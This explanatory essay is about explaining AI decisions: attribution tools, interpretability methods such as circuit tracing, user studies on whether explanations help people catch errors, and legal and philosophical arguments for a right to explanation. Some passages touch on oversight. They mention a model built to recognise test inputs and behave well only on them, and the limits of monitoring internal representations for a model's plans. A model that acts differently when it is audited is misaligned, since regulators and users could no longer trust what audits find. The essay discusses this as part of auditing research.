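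The researchers then compared six tools on four datasets. On a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was even lower on the German loan data, which has 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of tools put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same positions. When LIME and SHAP both scored large patches of an image, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. But the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of almost zero.

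Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 users from universities and industry. In 86 per cent of the answers about how to resolve a conflict, users either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as always trusting a favourite tool, or did not know what to do.

Explanation tools can disagree without any of them being wrong. Plain gradients measure the effect of a tiny change in an input, while SHAP measures the effect of having the input at all, so they could both be right about the same refusal, as the counterfactual and the Shapley shares were in the bank example. But a bank with several defensible explanations can choose the one that suits it. A law that requires "the principal reasons" does not prevent this unless it also specifies how to calculate them.

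*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation tools agree more often. Explanations that agree can still misrepresent how the model reached its output, because two tools can make the same mistake.

### Examining the internal computation

The methods above infer a model's reasons from its inputs and outputs, sometimes using gradients. Researchers who look inside a language model find, as Olah described, that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they try to break the model's internal state into more meaningful pieces.

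A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first, the numbers that pass through it as it works. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from a. In a simple version,

a = ReLU(Wₑx + b), x̂ = W_d a

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts the matrices Wₑ and W_d and the numbers b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|aᵢ|. The first term punishes inaccuracy and the second punishes using many entries at once. Researchers call each entry of a a feature, in a different sense from the features of a loan application, and work out what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

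*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used a set of these autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with one for each of the model's 26 layers. The set had 425,984 features in all, and roughly 100 were active in each layer at a time.

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in a model but not how the model calculated it. To study the calculation, researchers use a related network called a transcoder. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, explains that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the output of a block of neurons from that same output, while a transcoder predicts the output from the block's input. Researchers can therefore substitute a transcoder for the block and trace how one feature influences another through it.

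In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders to trace how Anthropic's models produce particular words. They trained a transcoder whose features could contribute to several later layers, and replaced the original model's blocks of neurons with it. The resulting "replacement model" is easier to read but less accurate. For each prompt, they then added corrections to cancel its errors and reused the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. With these adjustments, the replacement gave exactly the same output as the original.

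Next they drew a graph of the features active on the prompt. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is aₛ × w(s→t), where aₛ is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight that connects them. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Because a graph can contain millions of arrows, the researchers removed the less influential parts. With their usual settings, about a tenth of the features and corrections remained, and the graph explained 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

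In one example, the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", given its first letter, N, and it wrote "DAG". The graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for producing their first letters, and from those features to the answer. To check a graph like this, researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small commercial model that gave the schoolbook account of its addition.

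The check is essential because the corrections guarantee matching output however badly the transcoder approximates the model, so the match proves very little. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that a transcoder could reproduce the activations perfectly and still compute them by a different mechanism.

### How much of a language model these methods cover

Researchers have no single figure for the share of a model they understand, and the figures they report measure different things. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their replacement for an 18-layer research model without corrections, its most likely next word-piece matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. They left out easy cases, in which the original was at least 80 per cent confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

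The transcoder's average normalised error in rebuilding the activations was about 11.5 per cent for the research model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features. In one sample graph for the research model, features and words from the prompt accounted for 80 per cent of the important inputs to each step. But only 61 per cent of the prompt's influence on the answer ran entirely through readable features, because a single unexplained step anywhere on a path rules out the whole path.

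Experiments on the original model gave mixed support. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching features off. Disturbing both the original and the replacement gave reasonably similar results one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

Some failures were more basic. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that it chose "B" because B was the label of the correct option. The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step took place in the attention, which the researchers had held fixed. When the model refused an oddly spelled request for malware, the part of the graph covering the request consisted almost entirely of corrections, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

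Researchers can also misname the features they find. Ameisen and colleagues labelled arithmetic features by reading the examples that activated them, then discovered that several labels were wrong when they checked every two-digit sum. They expected worse mistakes with subtler ideas, such as different kinds of refusal, where there is no complete list of cases to check.

A newer method goes after a different part of the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in a position to put into words, whether or not it did so. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the model's internal state h at one position in the text would affect the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

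J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

The researchers use a method they call the Jacobian lens. They multiply an internal state by J_ℓ, then apply the model's usual last step, which converts the final state into scores for words. This gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say. In one test, they asked the model to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Midway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. In another test, they asked it to think of a sport. It was about to name soccer, but when they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it named rugby.

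About 25 of these word patterns were typically active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. That percentage understates how much they matter. The researchers split the model's representations of concepts into a part the lens could read and a much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. The readable part seems to matter most for what the model can report and reason about flexibly.

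However, routine processing can bypass it. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that the lens can identify only concepts that have their own single word-piece, and that it lists them without showing how they relate. A list containing "debt", "job" and "refuse" would not show whether debt or job history caused a refusal. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these patterns would reveal every plan a model might carry out.

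Explanations of smaller models can also be incomplete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews an experiment on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, in which about 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour in making verbs agree with their subjects. But the smaller sets of features that the experimenters interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, where 1 would mean they fully reproduced the behaviour. The model also broke down when the experimenters removed the part that the features did not explain.

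Building a model to be readable may work better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a language model designed so that few neurons are active at once. In one example, 11 neurons gave the word "eat" 95 per cent of its original probability when every other neuron was switched off. When only those 11 were switched off, the rest of the model still gave it 20 per cent, so the 11 were not a complete explanation. The example also covers only one word in one specially built model, which is very different from a commercial system.

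Short explanations may not exist for most of what ordinary models do. Circuit analysis assumes that a small part of the network does most of the computation for a given output, but *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) treats that assumption as an open question. If the computation is widely spread, better tools might give more complete explanations that people still couldn't use.

### What a regulator could verify

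Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations for a regulator to check. If the bank claims that the applicant would have got the loan without her debt, an official can rerun her application without it. This works only if the bank has kept the version of the model it used and the exact data it entered, because a later version might give a different answer. The writer Peter McCluskey has proposed testing explanations in a similar way, by varying the inputs. If the rerun ends in approval, it confirms the bank's claim, but it does not show that debt was the only thing that mattered, or that the bank told her about the most useful change.

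The official can also change the applicant's recorded sex and nothing else. If the decision changes, the model treats men and women differently. Even if it doesn't, the model might still discriminate through something correlated with sex, such as a history of part-time work. A firm could also build a model, like Slack and colleagues', that recognises altered applications and behaves well only on those. The regulator should therefore also look at decisions about real applicants.

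A regulator can check the arithmetic of a feature attribution if it has the bank's model, the comparison group, and the tool's name and settings. It can then recalculate the shares of 30 and 20 and confirm that they add up to 50. It could also change the comparison group to see whether the reasons change. But it cannot show that 30 and 20 were the true reasons, because another reasonable comparison gave 40 and zero. A law that relies on attribution should fix the comparison group in advance, or at least make the bank disclose it. Otherwise the bank can choose the group after seeing which reasons each one produces.

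A regulator needs the model's weights to examine its internal computation, or a developer willing to run the tests under supervision. Outsiders can already do some of this for open models. Anthropic released software that draws graphs for several popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

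These tools are much better at confirming a specific suspicion than at ruling one out. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess written loan applications, and an examiner finds a feature for women's names that pushes the model towards refusal. If suppressing that feature in the original model turns refusals into acceptances, she has strong evidence of discrimination. If she finds no such feature, she still cannot certify the model as fair, because bias may arise in its attention or in the part of its computation that the tools don't capture.

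## What people can do with an explanation

Even a true explanation is useful only if someone can act on it. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her debt was too high. If she has already paid off the debt, she can ask the bank to correct its records. Otherwise, she can contest the reason if it is unfair, or reduce her debt before applying again. The loan officer might use the same explanation to catch a bad recommendation from the bank's model before it goes out. An auditor who reads a thousand such explanations might notice that the model often penalises part-time work, and check whether this indirectly penalises women.

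The moral arguments for a right to explanation mainly concern the applicant. Controlled experiments tend to test people in the loan officer's position, and their results are much less encouraging.

### Hidden mistakes and planning ahead

People cannot object to a criterion they do not know about. Cardiff University gives the example of a college that judges applicants by gender or taste in music. If the college had to explain its decisions, a rejected applicant could see that it had treated her unfairly and hold it to account. Applicants with no complaint benefit too, because they can trust that someone would notice unfair treatment.

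Explanations would help people plan even if the college never made a mistake. A pupil who knows that it looks at maths grades and community service can decide how to spend her time years before she applies. People need the same kind of knowledge about decisions on mortgages, citizenship and social benefits. The Cardiff essay argues that governments have a duty to help people flourish, which is why people expect them to provide education and housing. It adds that people need to plan ahead to flourish, and concludes that an AI system should not be used where the stakes are high if nobody can explain its decisions.

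But the pupil needs to know the criteria before she applies. She could learn them from a published list, while an explanation of her rejection would come too late for that year's application. The argument from planning therefore supports publishing rules more than it supports explaining individual decisions.

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh builds both ideas into a fuller argument. She starts from informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this, because the police arrest him without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh sees a milder case of the same problem in Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex, proprietary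 model in 2009 to rate its teachers and used the ratings in deciding whom to fire. The fired teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to something only if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and doesn't impose too great a burden. She thinks the interest in self-advocacy is important enough when an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it, as is the case with many employers, lenders and welfare offices.

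Evidence of unfairness is often easier to get than an explanation, but people may need the explanation to use the evidence. Vredenburgh gives the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and Behm had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence alone, but Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have known what it meant. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her for her credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this is doubtful. She needs to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant before she can argue that it isn't.

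Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state the general rule they applied and their reasons for it. To help people plan, they should also say what tends to lead to the outcome the rule is meant to reward, such as repaying a loan. That information describes a general pattern, unlike the counterfactuals the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian phone case.

Knowing the general rule a system follows can be enough to expose a mistake. An Australian government program known as Robodebt looked for people who had received too much in welfare payments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the program sent them demands for money they did not owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own cases.

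Robodebt also supports an objection to Vredenburgh. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, argues that in most cases no such right exists, because an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to get, or a worse way to secure the benefits than some alternative. The Australian government could have published its formula without owing anyone an individual explanation. Vredenburgh's rule-based right is less vulnerable to this objection than a right to know the exact causes of each decision, but only because it requires something closer to published rules.

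Vredenburgh also accepts that many people could not use a correct explanation without help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason for a refusal. A caseworker could previously have told them which form or signature was missing, but after the change they had nobody to call. She therefore wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates along with explanations. When the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

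### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start with a person agreeing to let a company use her data. They describe consent as having four parts: the person, the company, the data processing she agrees to, and what the company tells her about it beforehand. For her consent to count, that explanation has to inform her reasonably well.

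A company that uses machine learning often cannot meet this condition, because it does not know in advance what the system will infer from a person's data or how it will use the result. Kim and Routledge think the company can make up for this only by assuring her that it will take responsibility for whatever happens. She also needs some evidence that the assurance is sincere, which the company can give by being ready to explain itself afterwards.

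Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. Someone the system has harmed or wronged has a right to a remedial explanation, because without one she cannot tell who is responsible or what they should put right. They add that a genuine apology includes an explanation. Their example is a couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband got a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, which ran the card with Apple, said it did not base decisions on gender, but this did not explain the difference.

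People who have suffered no harm have a right to an updating explanation of how a company has used their data. Trust should change with the evidence, so they need new information to decide whether to keep trusting the company. Kim and Routledge compare them to a patient who agrees to let a surgeon remove some tissue. If researchers later want to use the tissue, she should have the chance to refuse.

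The argument is less convincing when it moves from accountability to explanation. A company could also show it was ready to answer for its decisions by submitting to independent audits or setting aside money for compensation. Kim and Routledge say that readiness to explain makes a "unique" contribution to trust, but later allow that other evidence might serve as well. They also concede that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where a decision-maker does not need consent. Tax offices and criminal courts do not ask for consent. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest for these institutions because people cannot avoid them.

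### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A loan officer who oversees a model has to accept its good recommendations and reject its bad ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people do this, using four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated apartment prices using a simple model that added up the value of features, including $350,000 for each bathroom. Some saw the whole formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two features or eight.

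People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. This made their estimates less accurate than they could have been, because on average the model's estimates were better than theirs.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced the apartment because it counted bathrooms without considering how few bedrooms there were. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Based on the reported test statistics, the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about a third in the second, which repeated the first at typical American prices. These effects are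 modest, but they are the opposite of what supporters of transparency would expect.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, participants did not write down estimates first, and the difference returned at slightly over a third of a standard deviation. Seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference among participants in that experiment who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

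The participants saw the actual formula, so unfaithful explanations cannot account for this result. A law requiring perfectly faithful explanations would not have helped them notice the third bathroom.

Explanations also have to be more useful than simpler aids. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy, the AI was so much more accurate than the people that it would have done better on its own. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

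Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. After screening, each version of the experiment had about 100 participants. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

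On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Those who also saw an explanation, in which LIME highlighted the most influential words, were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, and having experts write them did not help.

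This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, an explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on that task and so learned to rely on it less.

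### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which might be easier to check than highlighted words, or just more persuasive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who knew some of the science but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and one group saw the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. The percentages below are calculated from the rates the researchers report.

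| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether the answer is right or wrong, but their figures support this only weakly. These explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points, but acceptance of wrong ones by only 2 to 5 points, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The group given no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted, at 47 per cent. Explanations that argued both sides look promising, because only they clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample, but that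 result also needs a larger study.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of an explanation depends on the task. In their first experiment, 27 people chose the missing panel in visual puzzles. They were right 37 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. When an explanation was added, either in words or as a heatmap on the image, they were right 49 per cent of the time, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

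A second experiment, with 100 people in five groups of 20, again found no gain in accuracy from explanations. When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation found the right answer 16 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for people who saw the probability the AI assigned to each option. That difference was not quite statistically significant.

In an experiment with four groups of 20 people, explanations from a language model greatly improved participants' accuracy on LSAT questions. Those who read the AI's explanation along with its answer were right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer. The AI alone scored 60 per cent, and people who read the expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study scored 55.5 per cent. When the AI was wrong, participants who read its explanation found the right answer 47.5 per cent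 of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who saw only its answer.

This is the best evidence here that explanations can help an overseer. Explanations may have helped because everything needed to check an argument about an LSAT question is in the question itself, so a careful reader can find the step that fails. Many official decisions can't be checked this way. A loan officer cannot tell from the file whether an applicant will repay, however clear the explanation of the model's prediction is. Even on the LSAT questions, people with explanations missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

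*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports earlier findings that explanations with links to sources can reduce overreliance on AI, although few people inspect the sources. It also cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice when the system shows how uncertain it is.

### Contesting a decision and catching an error

The refused applicant is much better placed to use an explanation than the loan officer. She has only one decision to consider, a strong reason to doubt it, and facts about her life that may be missing from the bank's data. The explanation gives her a claim to check against those facts. An Australian with seasonal work needed only her payslips to see that she had not earned the same amount every fortnight.

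The loan officer has many decisions to check, most of them probably right, and he knows little about each applicant beyond what is in the file. The explanation mainly gives him a reason to agree. If the model has ignored something important, he has to notice that the explanation leaves it out, like the people looking at the three-bathroom apartment. In the experiments, people often got help with this from something other than an explanation of the model, either making their own estimate first or reading a warning that the case was unusual.

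An explanation can improve an office's overall accuracy without making it safer. If a tool is usually right and explanations persuade staff to overrule it less often, staff will reject fewer good recommendations. But they may also accept more of the rare bad ones, which the human check is meant to catch.

People contest only the decisions that go against them. Nobody appeals a loan that the bank should have refused, and a defendant whom a court wrongly releases as low-risk will not ask for the reasons. A right to explanation can therefore correct many wrongful refusals, but not wrongful approvals.

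Auditors have the most to gain from seeing how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartment after reading the formula and seeing that the model would greatly overvalue extra bathrooms. Showing participants the same formula made them worse at spotting the mistake. But the researchers were looking for weaknesses in the whole model and didn't have a stream of cases to get through.

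Auditors often need data on outcomes before they need an explanation. Vredenburgh points out that American discrimination law relies on statistical patterns, because a single rejection rarely reveals a motive. If an employer hires people from one group at 80 per cent or less of the rate for the most successful group, officials treat this as evidence of discrimination, and the employer then has to justify its procedure. An explanation matters at that stage because it may show whether the employer had a good reason for the criterion that caused the gap.

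How much a right to explanation achieves depends on how many people use it and how often they then get a decision changed. The experiments cannot measure this, because their participants had not asked for explanations and had nothing to appeal. Counts of requests, appeals and reversals would be much better evidence. The right can be hard to use. CK, the customer in the Austrian phone case, was still in court years after an earlier ruling in her favour. Colorado's automatic notices make the process easier to start, but the human review that people can request there may matter as much. As Vredenburgh notes, people challenging a refusal of benefits need both a way to appeal and an explanation that helps them tell whether they have grounds.

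## What an explanation requirement costs, and what could be required instead

An explanation can help some refused applicants, but lawmakers have to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of requiring one. A bank may have to give up a more accurate model, or spend money on explanations that would have protected more people if spent on testing. In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate, as Zerilli, Knott and colleagues report in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). The committee also thought it unacceptable to use a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

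### Accuracy

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks did best. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

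The project chose logistic regression anyway. Another of its models, a set of readable rules, had learned that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in serious danger. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to remove it but could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low risk because doctors treated them aggressively.

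Accuracy scores could not have revealed the problem. The patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so rating asthmatics as low-risk improved a model's score.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried a more flexible kind of readable model, known as GA2M, on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and g converts the probability to a scale on which separate contributions add up. Each fⱼ is a graph that shows how one feature, such as age, affects the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that shows how two features jointly affect it. The model had 46 features and ten heat maps. It learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see it on the graph and delete or redraw it. The same method worked on a much larger task, predicting which patients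 would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Caruana and colleagues did not include a neural network in this comparison. They mention that earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia patients, which would put those networks roughly level with GA2M.

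Even a readable model has to be checked carefully. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes one trained on the same patients that predicted a lower risk for people over 100 than for people 20 years younger, and a sharp rise in risk between the ages of 86 and 87. Two kinds of opaque model had the same pattern, but it was harder to detect in them. Seeing the pattern does not show whether it is real, and *GAM Changer* notes that finding the true effect of age would take further causal research.

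In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She finds that complex models often do no better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes, ages and past debts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

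Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with CORELS, an algorithm that looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicted no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

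A long questionnaire also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if published. The comparison is therefore good evidence that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but much weaker evidence about neural networks. She relies there on other research, which found readable and standard machine-learning models about equally good at predicting reoffending.

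The trade-off is real for other kinds of data, such as images and text. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) limits its claim for GA2M to problems with a moderate number of meaningful features. A pixel means nothing by itself, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Grieman and Early argue in *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation* (2023) that readable models are not powerful enough for the complex tasks people now expect of AI. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in image recognition, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

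Nobody seems to have built a readable model that rivals a leading language model. If the law required readable models, a bank might lose little or no accuracy in scoring loans, but a company offering a general-purpose chatbot would have no comparable model to switch to.

Some tasks that involve text do not need an opaque model to make the final decision. The New York team's data included free-text repair records, but its most accurate models were small and used meaningful features. A bank could use a language model to find an applicant's employment dates in her letter, then score her with a readable model. The language model might get a date wrong, but a clerk could check it against the letter.

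Rudin suggests two possible rules. The first would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performed equally well. She admits that this could discourage companies if lawmakers applied it too broadly, because companies could no longer charge for each prediction if anyone could copy the model. Readable models also take more expertise and computing to build. Her weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones were on the same task. This would cost much less, and lawmakers would learn how large the trade-off between accuracy and readability is in each field.

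A law that accepts post-hoc explanations doesn't reduce accuracy, because the opaque model still makes the decisions. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and their co-authors, quoted in HealthExec, observe that such explanations only approximate the opaque model's outputs, and they oppose requiring them in health care. A lawmaker who accepts post-hoc explanations to preserve accuracy therefore has to deal with explanations that may misrepresent how the model decides.

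Disclosure has other drawbacks. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists three: people could lose privacy if datasets become public, companies could lose their competitive edge, and people could game the system. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to game, since whatever raises someone's credit score ought to make her a better borrower. This is true of paying off debt, but a fraud detector has to look for signs that criminals could easily avoid if they knew them.

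### The standard for people

A loan officer who refuses an applicant can give a reason, but it may not be the real one. Zerilli and colleagues cite the observation that credit assessors are often swayed in the first few seconds by how well an applicant is dressed. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the other picture. Most did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

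Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* opposes an argument that Zerilli and colleagues build on such evidence. They argue that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, so it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. People do apply a double standard. In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

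Zerilli and colleagues want a right to explanation, and object only to demands for an account of a system's inner workings. People explain their decisions by naming the considerations behind them, not by describing their neurons. They think an AI explanation should likewise state how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. This comes close to what the EU's Court of Justice later suggested in CK's case. Their objection applies to the House of Lords committee's "full" explanation, but hardly at all to the laws now in force.

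Giving a reason can also affect a person's later decisions, unlike a machine's. If a manager says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience, a colleague can ask why she hired someone with less. Having given the reason, she will usually try to act on it in future. In follow-up experiments with the swapped faces, people tended to keep choosing the face they had defended. A LIME explanation doesn't change a bank's model, which will make later decisions in the same way whatever reason the bank gives.

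A bank can be held accountable for its model's decisions even if no one can explain how the model reached them. Ben Wagner told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that explainability is not enough by itself. He wanted someone to be meaningfully accountable, a means of appeal, and an outside body to settle disagreements. He also warned that organisations come to depend on automated systems, so the rules need to be strong early. This is a good argument for early regulation, but it puts accountability ahead of explainability.

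Zerilli and colleagues reply that sanctions exist because people's motives can lead them astray, and that machines don't need such incentives. But the bank that chose the model has motives, such as saving money on checks.

A higher standard for machines may also take little effort to meet. A bank can rerun its model on an application with only the applicant's sex changed, which it cannot do with a loan officer's judgement. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard, but only for two kinds of situation.

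### What developers can tell a regulator

In December 2017, Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who was then a Google vice-president, told a Reuters event in Toronto that AI would be "a big issue" for regulators. PYMNTS's *Google Predicts AI Will Be An Issue For Regulators* adds, in paraphrase rather than quotation, that neural networks teach themselves, so their developers cannot tell regulators exactly how they work.

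Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a model exactly would be the model, so nobody would need both. The computer scientist Edward Lee argues in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?* that a list of every calculation in a network would fully account for its decision, but that no person would accept it as an explanation. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher John Searle. If physics governs everything, someone could in principle explain the war in Ukraine by the movements of protons and electrons, but that wouldn't help anyone understand the war.

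No developer could comply with a law that required an explanation of a large network to be both exact and short, and Dean Ball has warned against rules that require perfect explainability. But a law can require less. American lenders have to give an applicant only the principal reasons for denying credit. Developers who can't fully explain a model can often still give a regulator useful information, such as which changes to an input would reverse a decision.

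The objection is more serious for a law that forbids the use of any system its developer cannot explain. Developers could not comply by trying harder, so the law would act as a ban on such systems. The ban might do little harm in credit scoring, because lenders can use readable models instead, but it could stop most current language model products.

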